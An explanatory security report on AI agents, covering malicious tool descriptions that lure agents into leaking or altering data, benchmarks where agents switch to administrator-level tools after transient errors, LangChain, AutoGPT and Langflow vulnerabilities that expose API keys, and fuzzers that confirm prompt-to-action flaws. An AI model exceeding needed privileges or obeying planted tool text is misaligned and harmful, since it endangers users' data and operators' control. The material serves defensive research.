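AutoGPT 0.4.2 gave the model 20 commands, even when the user only wanted a summary of a web page. Developers who build their own agents often include unnecessary tools too, because frameworks bundle tools together. LangChain's Gmail toolkit, for example, contains five tools. LangChain recommends importing whole toolkits so that the agent can pick the most suitable tool and continue if another is unavailable.

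Every extra tool adds to what the agent can do wrong. An attacker may have written the tool to get data from the other tools. Even if none of the tools are malicious, the agent may use a powerful one for a job that a less powerful one could do.

### A malicious tool among honest ones

In LangChain and LlamaIndex, a tool cannot normally read another tool's results. But the model receives all the results and can include them in the arguments it passes to other tools. A tool without access to the user's email can therefore still receive the text of a message that another tool has retrieved.

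Li, Cui and colleagues studied how an attacker could exploit this in *Les Dissonances*, a paper for the February 2026 NDSS security conference. The attack begins with the malicious tool's description, which the attacker writes and the model uses to decide whether to call the tool. The description presents the tool as a useful companion to a legitimate one. In one test, the legitimate tool found financial news about a company but needed the company's stock ticker symbol. The researchers added a tool that offered to look up tickers. The agent called it just before the news tool, even though the model, GPT-4o mini, could supply the tickers correctly by itself.

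A malicious tool can also be presented as a way to check a legitimate tool's output, so that the agent runs it afterwards, or as an alternative to the legitimate tool. In a test with 30 search questions, a Qwen2.5 model chose the researchers' search tool over Google Search every time.

A malicious tool steals data by requesting more information than it needs, which the model then supplies. One tool, advertised as checking a traveller's location, received the user's physical address whenever the agent had it in its context. A malicious tool can also tamper with data by changing the input or output of a legitimate tool. In one run, the malicious tool changed the ticker, turning a question about Netflix's share price into one about Nike's.

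These tools can work as described, so the user may notice nothing wrong. Code review may also miss the problem, because some toolkits load tool descriptions from a server when the agent starts, and the reviewer might never see the text that the model receives.

### Fifty of 66 tools

Li and colleagues collected 281 tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex collections. They left out those that required a paid account or a complicated set-up, such as an online shop, and could run 66. For each one, their testing program, Chord, generated malicious companion tools and gave an agent tasks that required the original tool. The researchers confirmed the results by hand.

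| Result | LangChain (37 tools) | LlamaIndex (29 tools) | Total (66 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious tool ran before or after the honest one | 27 | 23 | 50 (76%) |
| Malicious tool obtained data | 27 | 21 | 48 (73%) |
| Malicious tool altered data | 22 | 23 | 45 (68%) |

The paper rounds the first two percentages down to 75% and 72%. Its introduction also describes the theft and tampering figures as shares of the 50 tools in the first row, but they are shares of all 66 tools.

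An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of five rounds, with the malicious tool in either position. This is a lenient standard, and Chord also rewrote descriptions that worked in fewer than three rounds. Even so, the median success rate for getting the malicious tool to run first was 100% for the affected tools in both collections. Tampering was less reliable, working in at least two of the five rounds for half of the affected tools.

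The 50 tools that Li and colleagues call vulnerable were affected because the model trusted the malicious tool next to them, not because their own code contains mistakes. The study also assumes that a developer has already imported the malicious tool, so the 76% is not the share of agents at risk. The researchers argue that such an import could easily happen, since outside contributors write many of the tools and the collections do little security review, but they do not estimate how often it does.

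Most of the tests used GPT-4o, now an old model. The malicious tool ran first in 75% of attempts with GPT-4o, 58% with GPT-oss 120B and 26% with Llama 4 Scout, which often called both tools at once or invented tool names. The researchers conclude that models with better reasoning are more susceptible because they can infer how the two tools work together. Similarly, weaker models in the earlier tests were not capable enough to carry out an attack. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and newer models may be more likely to avoid such tools.

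The researchers also tested four existing defences on ten of the affected tools. The malicious tool ran first in 78% of attempts without a defence, and in 60% to 77% with one. None of the defences reduced data theft when it ran first. One defence removes tools that the task does not need, but the malicious tool looked necessary. Others search tool outputs for instructions that seem out of place, but these attacks contained none.

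IsolateGPT, a system that keeps tools apart, did not keep the malicious tool out either. In all ten runs, GPT-4o planned to use the malicious tool right after the legitimate one. IsolateGPT requires the user's permission before one tool can use another's data, so the user could still have refused. Li and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because people tire of permission requests. They reported the problem to the developers of both frameworks and recommend automatic vetting of the tool collections.

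### Two database tools, one question

An agent can also misuse its tools without an attacker. Suppose the job marketplace's chatbot has two database tools. The first uses an account that can only read the job postings, and the second uses an administrator's account that can read and change everything. A visitor asks how many jobs there are in London. Either tool can run this query:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM job_postings WHERE location = 'London'`

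A visitor who asks an agent for a number from a database gets the same answer whether the agent uses an administrator's account or one that cannot delete data. But if the model mistakenly wrote a DELETE statement, it would work only from the administrator's account.

Suppose the agent tries the read-only tool and gets an error because the database is briefly unavailable. It can try again, tell the visitor about the problem, or switch to the administrator's tool. The error has nothing to do with permissions, so the agent has no good reason to switch to a tool with more of them.

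### How often agents choose the stronger tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) calls this behaviour over-privileged tool selection and measures it with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and education. Each scenario contains a request and six simulated tools, three weaker and three stronger, and any one of them can complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager. The weaker tools use the normal personnel process, while the stronger ones bypass it, for example by writing directly to the employee database. Two language models and human reviewers checked that every tool could complete its task.

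The first call to each weaker tool returns a temporary error, and the second succeeds. The stronger tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns and does not see which tools the researchers class as stronger.

The main measure is the over-privileged tool use rate, or OPUR@5. Let *p*(*t*) be the privilege level of a tool *t*, and let *U* be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet tried. A call to tool *h* is over-privileged if *U* contains a tool *l* with

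*p*(*l*) < *p*(*h*)

OPUR@5 is the share of scenarios in which the agent, within five turns, makes at least one call to a tool with more rights than the task needs. A second measure counts how many different weaker tools the agent tries before it first uses a stronger one.

Yang and colleagues tested eleven models, and six had rates above 30%. The highest was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Rates in the database scenarios alone were similar, at 66.3% for Qwen3-8B, 9.6% for GPT-5.2 and 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

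Most of GPT-5.2's over-privileged choices followed an error. In 5 scenarios it started with a stronger tool, in 13 it switched to a stronger tool after trying one weaker tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the scenarios without errors and confirmed that errors make agents more likely to use stronger tools. Without errors, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8% of scenarios, compared with 70% when the weaker tools failed at first. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6% and 88%. The ToolPrivBench rates therefore show how agents react to failed calls, and would probably be much lower in everyday use, where tools do not fail on every first call.

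In another respect, OPUR@5 understates the problem. Consider the two database tools again. If the agent tries the read-only tool once, gets an error and switches to the administrator's tool, the measure does not count this as over-privileged, because no weaker tool remains untried. Yet a second attempt with the read-only tool would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted every scenario in which the agent used a stronger tool at any point:

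| Model | OPUR@5, Yang and colleagues | OPUR@5, Parkinson and colleagues | Any use of a stronger tool, Parkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

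By this count, Kimi K2.5 goes from fairly cautious to the worst in the table. It usually tried each weaker tool once and then used a stronger one.

Llama's low rates in the second study are misleading, because after an error it often called a tool that did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was cautious. It usually tried each weaker tool once, reported the errors and stopped, and it completed only 20% of the tasks. Whether that is a failure depends on the job. Most people would prefer an assistant that tries again, but they might prefer one that gives up if the alternative is bypassing the personnel department.

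### Vague requests

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with no attacker and no simulated errors. The models first had to choose a skill, a document that describes a type of task and its limits. They chose one with more rights than necessary, or gave no usable answer, for 36% to 53% of the requests. In the second part, each model received a skill and had to choose tools within the skill's limits. The failure rates were 45% to 67%.

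These rates are much higher than the results without errors in ToolPrivBench, largely because many of the requests were vague. Models failed to choose the right skill 3% to 17% of the time when a request made the necessary rights fairly clear, but 75% to 87% of the time when the wording suggested a broader task than the user needed. In some of the latter cases, the broader skill may have been a reasonable choice given the wording.

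The rates for tools probably overstate the problem too, since any tool outside the smallest sufficient set counted as over-privileged, even if it was no more powerful than those in the set. Still, the models were given the skill's limits and often exceeded them, so written limits did not reliably constrain the models, just as the rules in the SQL chatbot's prompt did not.

### Instructions and labels

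An obvious remedy is to tell the model to use the tool with the fewest permissions and, after an error, to retry it or try another at the same level. Yang and colleagues found that this helped, but less so after repeated errors. Parkinson and colleagues tested the same kind of instruction and also added a label to each tool's description. The label gave the type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. This table shows how often models used any stronger tool:

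| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 71.7% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 53.5% | 73.0% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.9% | 67.3% | 71.3% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 69.1% | 76.5% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 3.3% |

Labels alone mostly made the models try more of the weaker tools before switching to stronger ones. Labels helped more when combined with the instruction on what to do after an error. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51% of the tasks without any stronger tool, up from 19%. DeepSeek-V3.2 used stronger tools slightly more often with the instruction alone, probably because it gave up less often and completed 86% of the tasks instead of 67%.

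The labels still had most of their effect on two small models when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. This helps developers who label tools imperfectly, but it also means that a model may follow a false label. An attacker who writes a malicious tool would want to label it as harmless, so the labels have to come from someone the developer trusts.

Ranking permissions on a single scale can also hide important differences. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. About 30% to 33% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, an API for Microsoft's services, had no single smallest set of permissions, because the alternatives allowed different operations and none was simply weaker than another. The same was true of 3.2% of tasks for Google. On Microsoft's own scale, a permission that reaches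 11 API addresses has the same level as one that reaches 355.

### Training a model to prefer weaker tools

Ordinary safety training does not seem to solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training with AgentAlign, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but the over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% for one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for the other. Changing an employee's manager is a harmless request, so training a model to recognise harmful requests would not lead it to refuse.

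The researchers therefore trained three small Qwen models specifically to prefer weaker tools. The models first learned from 1,994 example runs in which an agent compared the tools' permissions and persisted with the weaker ones. They then practised on new scenarios and received rewards for their choices:

| What the model did | Basic reward |
|---|---|
| Completed the task with weaker tools only | 1 |
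| Tried every weaker tool but did not complete the task with them alone | 0.3 |
| Used a stronger tool before trying every weaker one | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0% after training. The rate after training was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers. Scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use changed little. The largest drop was in Qwen3-4B's tool-use score, from 79.4% to 76.1%.

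The reward has the same gap as OPUR@5. A model that tries each weaker tool once and then uses a stronger one still earns 0.3, which is less than it would earn by retrying but more than it would for most other failures. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models switching later, as they did with labels. The published rates do not count late switches, so they cannot show whether this happened.

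The training and test scenarios did not overlap, but Yang and colleagues designed both with weaker tools that failed once and then worked. The models may have partly learned that retrying works in this kind of test.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) gives some reason to suspect that training a model to use fewer rights helps mainly on tasks like those it was trained on. Tu and Tu trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks of their own, in which the agent ran commands and used outside services. On new tasks of the same general kind, the trained model exceeded the necessary rights in 0.79% of runs, down from 4.56% before training. On the ToolPrivBench benchmark, however, the rate hardly changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%.

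Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them based on ToolPrivBench. The rate fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% with an instruction to use the fewest permissions. Training can evidently make a model more restrained, but the restraint may not carry over to situations that look different from those in training. They recommend using this training alongside permission checks outside the model, not in place of them.

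### The model's choice and the developer's

In ToolPrivBench, no task requires a stronger tool. A developer who removed the stronger tools would reduce every rate to zero and lose only some convenience when a weaker tool fails. Likewise, no visitor's question in the job marketplace requires the administrator's tool, so if the chatbot has that tool and misuses it, the developer is mainly at fault.

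The 2025 preprint of *Les Dissonances* makes developers and operators responsible for choosing an agent's tools, and notes that they may provide more tools than a task will use. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) advises developers and operators to give each agent a role limited to the data its task needs, and to restrict its tools to approved actions.

The model's choice of tool matters more when an agent legitimately needs both tools. A marketplace employee might ask an assistant to count postings in the morning and delete a fraudulent one in the afternoon. If the assistant has permission for both jobs, it can use the administrator's tool just to count. Parkinson and colleagues distinguish permission to use a tool from the choice of the weakest tool that can do the job. Choosing that tool makes an accidental deletion less likely.

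An agent that chooses the weaker tool for one question still has access to the stronger one. If an attacker plants instructions in a job posting, the agent may read them with the read-only tool and then call the administrator's tool. ToolPrivBench contains no attackers, so it does not test whether a model trained to prefer weaker tools would resist. The developer can limit the damage by replacing the administrator's tool with one that deletes a single posting, so that an attacker could still get a posting deleted but not the users table.

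It makes less sense to blame the model when a tool is malicious. Looking up a ticker before searching for financial news is sensible, and the tool's description gave the model no reason to refuse. The developer who imported the tool was better placed to check who wrote it, although the code might not have shown what the model would later read. The people who run the tool collections could make the same check, which would protect every developer who uses those collections.

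## Flaws in the frameworks' own code

Even a developer who gives an agent only the tools it needs and checks who wrote them has to trust the framework. Most of a framework is ordinary code that saves conversations, checks logins and starts tools, with the same kinds of flaws as other software. Some of these flaws can do more damage than prompt injection. An attacker who deceives an agent can use that agent's permissions, but one who uses a framework flaw to take over the server may get the credentials of every agent running on it.

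### How LangChain saves its objects

A running program keeps much of its data in objects, which combine values with the code that works on them. In LangChain, chat messages and connections to models are objects. To save an object in a file or send it to another program, LangChain first serialises it, which means converting it into text. Deserialisation rebuilds the object from that text.

The text consists of dictionaries, which are sets of named values. LangChain reserves one name as a marker. If a dictionary contains the marker, the loading code builds the LangChain object that the dictionary describes. Otherwise it treats the dictionary as plain data.

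Loading saved text is safe only if outside data cannot be mistaken for one of LangChain's own objects. Programmers normally ensure this by escaping, which means wrapping any outside data that contains the marker for such objects so that the loading code treats it as ordinary data. LangChain's saving functions instead wrote outside dictionaries containing the marker into the text unchanged, and the loading code then treated them as LangChain objects.

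Cyata (2025), a company that sells security for AI agents, found this flaw, CVE-2025-68664, in langchain-core, LangChain's central package. Nobody had noticed it for two and a half years. Cyata's researcher explains that the code was missing a step but contained no visible mistake. The step was missing from the saving functions, while the researcher had been studying the loading functions.

### From a model's reply to an API key

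An attacker can have a model write the marker, so they do not need access to the saved text. A model's reply includes fields besides its text, such as details about the response, and prompt injection can influence their contents. Some LangChain functions save these fields while streaming a record of the agent's run, and LangChain may later load them. GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), a copy of LangChain's advisory, describes this as the most common route for an attack. The developer has little reason to suspect the loaded text, because the application itself saved it.

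API keys were the obvious target. Developers often keep them in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. A saved object, including one made by an attacker, could refer to such a variable by name, and by default the loading code filled in the value. If the application then put the object somewhere the attacker could see, such as the message history, the attacker could read the key. Cyata also found a permitted type of object that sends a web request as soon as LangChain builds it. The request could carry a key to the attacker's server even if the attacker never saw a reply from the application.

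LangChain already limited loading to object types from its own packages and some related ones. Cyata found no way to run its own code on the server through loading alone. The application would also have had to then fill in a template from the attacker's object.

GitHub rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. US government analysts added an assessment to NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) that works out to 8.2. The two assessments differ only on whether the harm extends beyond the vulnerable software. The higher score seems more reasonable because a stolen key gives access to other systems.

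Neither score measures how many applications were at risk. Cyata counted about 98 million downloads in a month, but automated systems download the same package repeatedly. An application was also exposed only if it used LangChain in one of 12 ways listed in the advisory. Neither Cyata nor LangChain measured how often a model would write the data needed for an attack into the right field.

Geordie's *LangChain Serialization Injection Enables Secret Extraction* (2025), a security vendor's notice, reported no known attacks when LangChain disclosed the flaw. Cyata withheld its full exploit to give users time to update, but LangChain's advisory included a short example.

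### What the fix changed

Cyata reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, and LangChain published a fix less than three weeks later. LangChain paid Cyata a reward of $4,000, up from a previous high of $125.

The saving functions now escape any plain dictionary that contains the marker. By default, the loading functions now build fewer types of object, reject a template format that can run code, and do not read keys from environment variables. These restrictions broke some existing applications, but they limit the damage if an attacker gets past the escaping.

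Corgea's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* reproduces the advisory for a second flaw, CVE-2026-44843. Some of LangChain's older functions still loaded every type of object on its list, more than they needed. The update that fixed this also closed a gap in the new escaping, which Cyata's researcher had reported too.

The second flaw affects fewer applications. An application is at risk only if it accepts structured data from users, passes it on without reducing it to a fixed form, and uses one of the older functions. A chatbot that accepts only plain text is unlikely to be exposed. In an exposed application, an attacker could add false messages to the saved conversation, including ones that look like the developer's instructions. Unsafe loading could therefore lead to prompt injection, the reverse of the order in the first flaw.

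LangChain is retiring the older functions. It advises developers never to load data that a user controls, and to list exactly which object types they expect.

LangChain's JavaScript version had a flaw much like the first one, and GitLab lists it separately. The version numbers for the second Python flaw come from DepScope's *langchain-core*.

| Flaw | Software | Affected versions | Severity | What the attacker needs |
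|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68664 | LangChain for Python | Before 0.3.81; 1.0.0 to before 1.2.5 | 9.3 | Influence over a model's reply or other data that LangChain saves |
| CVE-2025-68665 | LangChain for JavaScript | Before 0.3.80; 1.0.0 to before 1.1.8 | 8.6 | Much the same |
| CVE-2026-44843 | LangChain for Python | 1.0.0 to before 1.3.3 | 8.2 | A way to submit structured data |

Other packages often install langchain-core automatically, so Cyata advises developers to check which version their application is actually running.

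### AutoGPT's disabled block

In 2023, an attacker who wanted to run code through AutoGPT had to plant a web page and rely on a trusting user. Exploiting two flaws in the newer AutoGPT Platform required only a user account.

People build agents on the AutoGPT platform from components called blocks. One block, meant for AutoGPT's own developers, installs new blocks by saving Python code on the server and running it. Its source code includes a warning that the block lets a user run code on the server and is for development only. The developers had marked the block as disabled, and according to the documentation, a disabled block cannot be run.

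Marking the block as disabled only removed it from the list that users see. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1078* (2026) explains that the code that ran a block on request checked whether the user had logged in but not whether the block was disabled. A logged-in user could still run the block if they knew its identifier, which was in AutoGPT's public source code.

A second route, for outside programs, required an API key with permission to run blocks. This gave little protection because any user could create a key with any permissions.

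NVD's *CVE-2026-24780 Detail* describes a flaw that let anyone with an account on a self-hosted AutoGPT server take over the server and read the credentials and API keys that all its users had stored. By default, anyone could register an account. If the operator had switched registration off, an attacker needed an existing account.

### Why the first fix was not enough

Version 0.6.44 of the platform fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-24780, by checking whether a block was marked as disabled when a user asked to run it on its own. But people mostly use the platform to run whole agents, which it stores as graphs of connected blocks. The validation before a graph runs still ignored the mark. NVD's *CVE-2026-26020 Detail* describes how a user could run the disabled block by including it in an agent.

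*Release autogpt-platform-beta-v0.6.48* (2026) lists the second fix, which added the missing check to graph validation. NVD published the two flaws on 29 January and 12 February 2026.

The first advisory had listed two routes to the block, and the maintainers' fix missed a third. A check placed in code that every route must pass through would probably have prevented both flaws. The maintainers could also have left the block out of the public version, since ordinary users had no reason to run it.

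Both flaws were failures of authorisation, the part of a program that controls what a logged-in user may do. The attacker sent the platform an ordinary request that no language model had to process, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would have made no difference.

GitHub rated the first flaw 8.6 and the second 9.4, although both ratings are based on the same required access and the same possible damage. The first is lower because it also accounts for the fact that example attack code existed but there were no known attacks. GitHub left the field for this information empty in the second rating, and an empty field is scored as the worst case.

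There is no public evidence that anyone exploited either flaw. For the first, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24780* includes an assessment by the US agency CISA, which recorded example code but no attacks. CISA made this assessment on the day NVD published the flaw, so it doesn't cover later attempts.

### Langflow and the first 20 hours

The clearest evidence of real attacks comes from Langflow, an open-source program in which users build agents by connecting components on a canvas. Qualys' *CISA Added Langflow Vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog (CVE-2026-33017)* (2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders run code on a Langflow server without logging in. They could submit the code by abusing a feature that lets users publish workflows for others to run.

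Langflow's developers published an advisory on 17 March 2026. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reported that the security company Sysdig saw attackers looking for vulnerable servers about 20 hours later and running attack scripts within 21 hours. In a news article reposted on longform.social, Sysdig noted that no ready-made exploit was on GitHub when the first attack came. The advisory contained enough detail for attackers to write their own.

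Operators therefore had less than a day to update before the attacks began. CISA added the flaw to its public list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and gave US government agencies until 8 April to fix it.

Attackers have also targeted other Langflow flaws. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768, which also let outsiders run Python code without logging in. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counted 275 internet addresses that tried to exploit another flaw between 19 and 31 August. CrowdSec does not report how many attempts succeeded.

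CISA's list does not include every flaw that attackers try to exploit. It contained six Langflow flaws at the end of August, but not the one that CrowdSec was tracking. If a LangChain or AutoGPT flaw is missing from the list, that is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has exploited it.

### What the attackers were looking for

Attackers looked for keys in most of the attacks that researchers describe in detail. Sysdig recorded four attempts to exploit the March flaw within hours of deploying Langflow, and one attacker copied the server's environment variables.

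Sysdig also watched an attacker find working keys to an Amazon cloud account on a Langflow server and use them to explore the account. Cyber Security News reported that within half an hour the attacker downloaded two programs, including one the attacker called KeyHunter, which was built to collect API keys from websites and cloud development platforms.

The Langflow flaw that CrowdSec described let an outsider read files on the server, including the secret key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. An attacker could use that key to forge a token and log in as another user.

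Later reports fit the same pattern but are less reliable. Digital Matters' *The Langflow Vulnerability Is Not the Story* (2026), a blog post, describes attackers in late August searching for OpenAI and Amazon credentials and for Langflow's own secret. Social media posts from November, collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), connect an older Langflow flaw to a campaign in which AI agents hunted for leaked credentials. According to the posts, someone using an address that Microsoft had tied to the campaign exploited the flaw to look for AI providers' keys on a decoy server. Langflow had fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0, released in 2025. The attack shows that somebody still thought the flaw worth trying, but because the target was a decoy, it doesn't show that real servers were still vulnerable.

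A thief can easily misuse a key to a model provider by running models at the owner's expense. A key to a database or cloud account may be worth much more. Plushcap's *CVE-2026-33017*, a summary of Sysdig's research, mentions the risk to databases connected to Langflow. None of these reports gives the total number of servers attackers broke into.

### Why agent servers hold so many keys

A customer-service agent might need one key for its model, another for its vector store and a third for the order database. A server that runs agents for a whole company may hold every agent's keys. It must be able to use those keys when nobody is there to type a password, for example when an outside event starts an agent.

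Encrypting the stored keys helps if a thief copies only the database. It does much less against an attacker who can run code inside the server program, because that program has to decrypt the keys to use them. IBM, which handles reports of flaws in Langflow, warns in *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation* that such an attacker could reach any secrets available to the program.

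According to IBM's *Langflow is affected by weaknesses in secret handling and sensitive configuration access*, Langflow generated the encryption key with a random number generator not designed for security if the operator's secret was shorter than 32 characters. Such generators can produce predictable numbers, which may make the key easier to reconstruct.

Limiting each agent's rights helps less here than it does against prompt injection. Suppose one agent can only read job postings and another can issue refunds. An attacker who deceives the first agent cannot issue a refund, but one who takes over the server both agents run on can use the second agent's key directly. Running the agents on separate servers would reduce this risk but leave more servers to maintain and update.

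Tools for building agents also make code execution unusually easy to reach. Langflow lets users write components in Python, so it runs their code by design. Whether this is a useful feature or a critical flaw depends largely on who can use it, and the login check keeps strangers out.

Many Langflow servers may not have required a password. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that automatic login, which signs every visitor in as an administrator, was on by default in version 1.12.8. A comment in Langflow's code warns that the setting is only for development, but an operator who never changed the default might not have seen it.

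### Repeated repairs

On 28 October 2026, IBM disclosed four more flaws in Langflow. Attackers could exploit two of them without an account. Version 1.13.0 fixed all four and turned automatic login off by default. Version 1.12.8, released the same day as 1.13.0, still had the flaws, so operators who stayed on the older series were not protected.

One of the four flaws involves a model. A user with a low-privilege account could get Langflow's built-in assistant to generate or submit code that runs commands on the server. The table lists these four flaws, two older ones, and the most recent one.

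| Flaw | What it could allow | Affected versions | Severity | Login needed | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Running code | Before 1.3.0 | 9.8 | No | On CISA's list since May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Reading files, including the login secret | Before 1.7.1 | 8.7 | No | Attempts from 275 addresses in August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-93680 | Bypassing security restrictions | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | 9.8 | No | None reported by 3 November |
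| CVE-2026-110186 | Running code | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | 9.8 | No | None reported by 3 November |
| CVE-2026-110193 | Running commands through the built-in assistant | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | 8.8 | Yes | None reported by 3 November |
| CVE-2026-110192 | Reading poorly protected credentials | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | 6.5 | Yes | None reported by 3 November |
| CVE-2026-127067 | Reading or altering data, disrupting service | 1.0.0 to 1.13.0 | 8.8 | Yes | None recorded |

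A public testing module for CVE-2026-93680 already existed by early November. It lists the tools a Langflow server offers but does not run code.

Langflow's developers, like AutoGPT's, sometimes fixed only part of a problem. IBM's August bulletin, *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal*, describes a login flaw that an earlier fix had only partly closed because it overlooked a default setting. Some visitors without credentials could still get administrator rights. IBM described one of the October flaws, which concerned automatic login, as another incomplete fix.

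The newest flaw in the table became public on 3 December. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) attributes it to a mix-up between the storage areas for users and for workflows, which let one logged-in user reach other users' data. It affects version 1.13.0, which IBM had told everyone to install five weeks earlier. Operators now need version 1.13.1.

An attacker who has copied a database key can still use it after a software update if nobody has replaced the key. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026), a German guide for operators, therefore advises anyone whose Langflow server was open to the internet to treat every key on it as stolen and replace them all.

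## Automated searches for unsafe paths from prompt to action

People found most of the flaws described so far by reading code or attacking a program by hand. This is slow, and it depends on somebody looking in the right place. Several research groups have therefore built programs that automatically check agents for places where untrusted text could become a database query, a web request or a command.

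### Sources, sinks and paths

Most of these programs use taint analysis, which *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps via Automated User-Scoped Taint Analysis* (Sen and Liu, 2026) describes as a standard technique for decades. Taint analysis treats any data that an outsider controls as tainted and follows it from the point where it enters the program being tested (the source) to see whether it can reach an operation that could do harm (the sink).

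On an ordinary search page in the job marketplace, the source might be the field where a visitor types a city, and the sink would be the function that runs a database query. The path between them is unsafe if the code copies the city straight into the query. A path from a minimum salary field is safe if the code first converts the entry to a whole number, because a number cannot contain a command.

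Static analysis searches for unsafe paths by examining the code without running it. It usually reports too many, because it may not detect that a check makes a path safe or that no outsider can reach the start of the path. It can also miss unsafe paths, especially when the application chooses which function to call only at run time.

### What a language model changes

On the search page, an analysis program can trace the city through the code to the query. In the chatbot, a model, rather than instructions in the code, turns the question into a query, so reading the code cannot show which questions lead to which queries.

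Static analysis also often fails to connect the chat window to the tool in an agent, because the model chooses the tool and the code doesn't specify which one will run.

An automated search can stop at the prompt, before the model runs. Psalm's *TaintedLlmPrompt* describes a PHP code checker that warns whenever a user's input can reach a prompt, as it can in almost every chatbot. A search can also start at the model's reply and treat everything the model writes as tainted. A third option is to run the agent with a real model and watch what happens.

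### LLMSmith's long list of candidates

LLMSmith, an early search program that Tong Liu and other researchers presented in 2024, looked for chains of function calls that led from a part of the software users could reach to a function that ran code. It then tested those chains with prepared attack prompts. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports that an early version found 13 flaws in six frameworks and flaws in 17 of 51 applications. Sixteen of those 17 applications let an attacker run code on the server.

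The paper on AgentFuzz, a later program, tested LLMSmith on 20 agents. LLMSmith reported 342 chains, of which only 10 were real flaws. In many of the others, no user could control the data that reached the sink, or the developer had already added a strict check. LLMSmith also missed 25 flaws, 16 because it recognized only three functions as sinks and nine because it could not follow the code where a function was chosen at run time.

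### How AgentFuzz confirms a path

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a fuzzer (a program that feeds another program many varied inputs and checks for failures). AgentFuzz uses a language model to write requests in ordinary English and revise them according to which of the agent's functions ran. Most fuzzers change their inputs more or less at random, which would turn a request into gibberish, and the agent would never call the right tool.

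AgentFuzz first uses static analysis to find the sensitive calls in the agent's code. It then sends requests to a local copy of the agent running with a real model, and reports a flaw only if a harmless test value from a request reaches one of those calls.

Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 open-source agents that offered a web service and had more than 1,000 stars on GitHub. All 20 ran on GPT-4o. AgentFuzz spent up to five minutes on each of 828 sensitive calls, and model use cost no more than about $7 per agent. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents.

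A model might pass on a harmless test value but refuse a harmful one. The researchers therefore attacked each flaw by hand on their own server, and all 34 attacks succeeded. Some needed prompt injection, here meaning extra text to override the model's instructions:

| What the attacker could do | Flaws | Attacks that needed prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Run program code | 13 | 9 |
| Make the server send forged requests | 10 | 0 |
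| Run operating-system commands | 5 | 3 |
| Run unauthorised database queries | 4 | 0 |
| Run code through a page or text template | 2 | 2 |

Tools routinely fetch web addresses and query databases, which probably explains why GPT-4o did both without persuasion. Newer models may be more careful, as GPT-5.2 was when TicketOracle's attacker asked for internal addresses.

Five of the 34 attacks also had to get around restrictions on what code could do. One of these targeted TaskWeaver, a Microsoft agent whose prompt told the model to reject requests that posed a security risk. That attack needed prompt injection too, so the instruction made it harder but did not prevent it. Half of the 34 attacks needed neither prompt injection nor a way around code restrictions.

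### AutoGPT's three flaws

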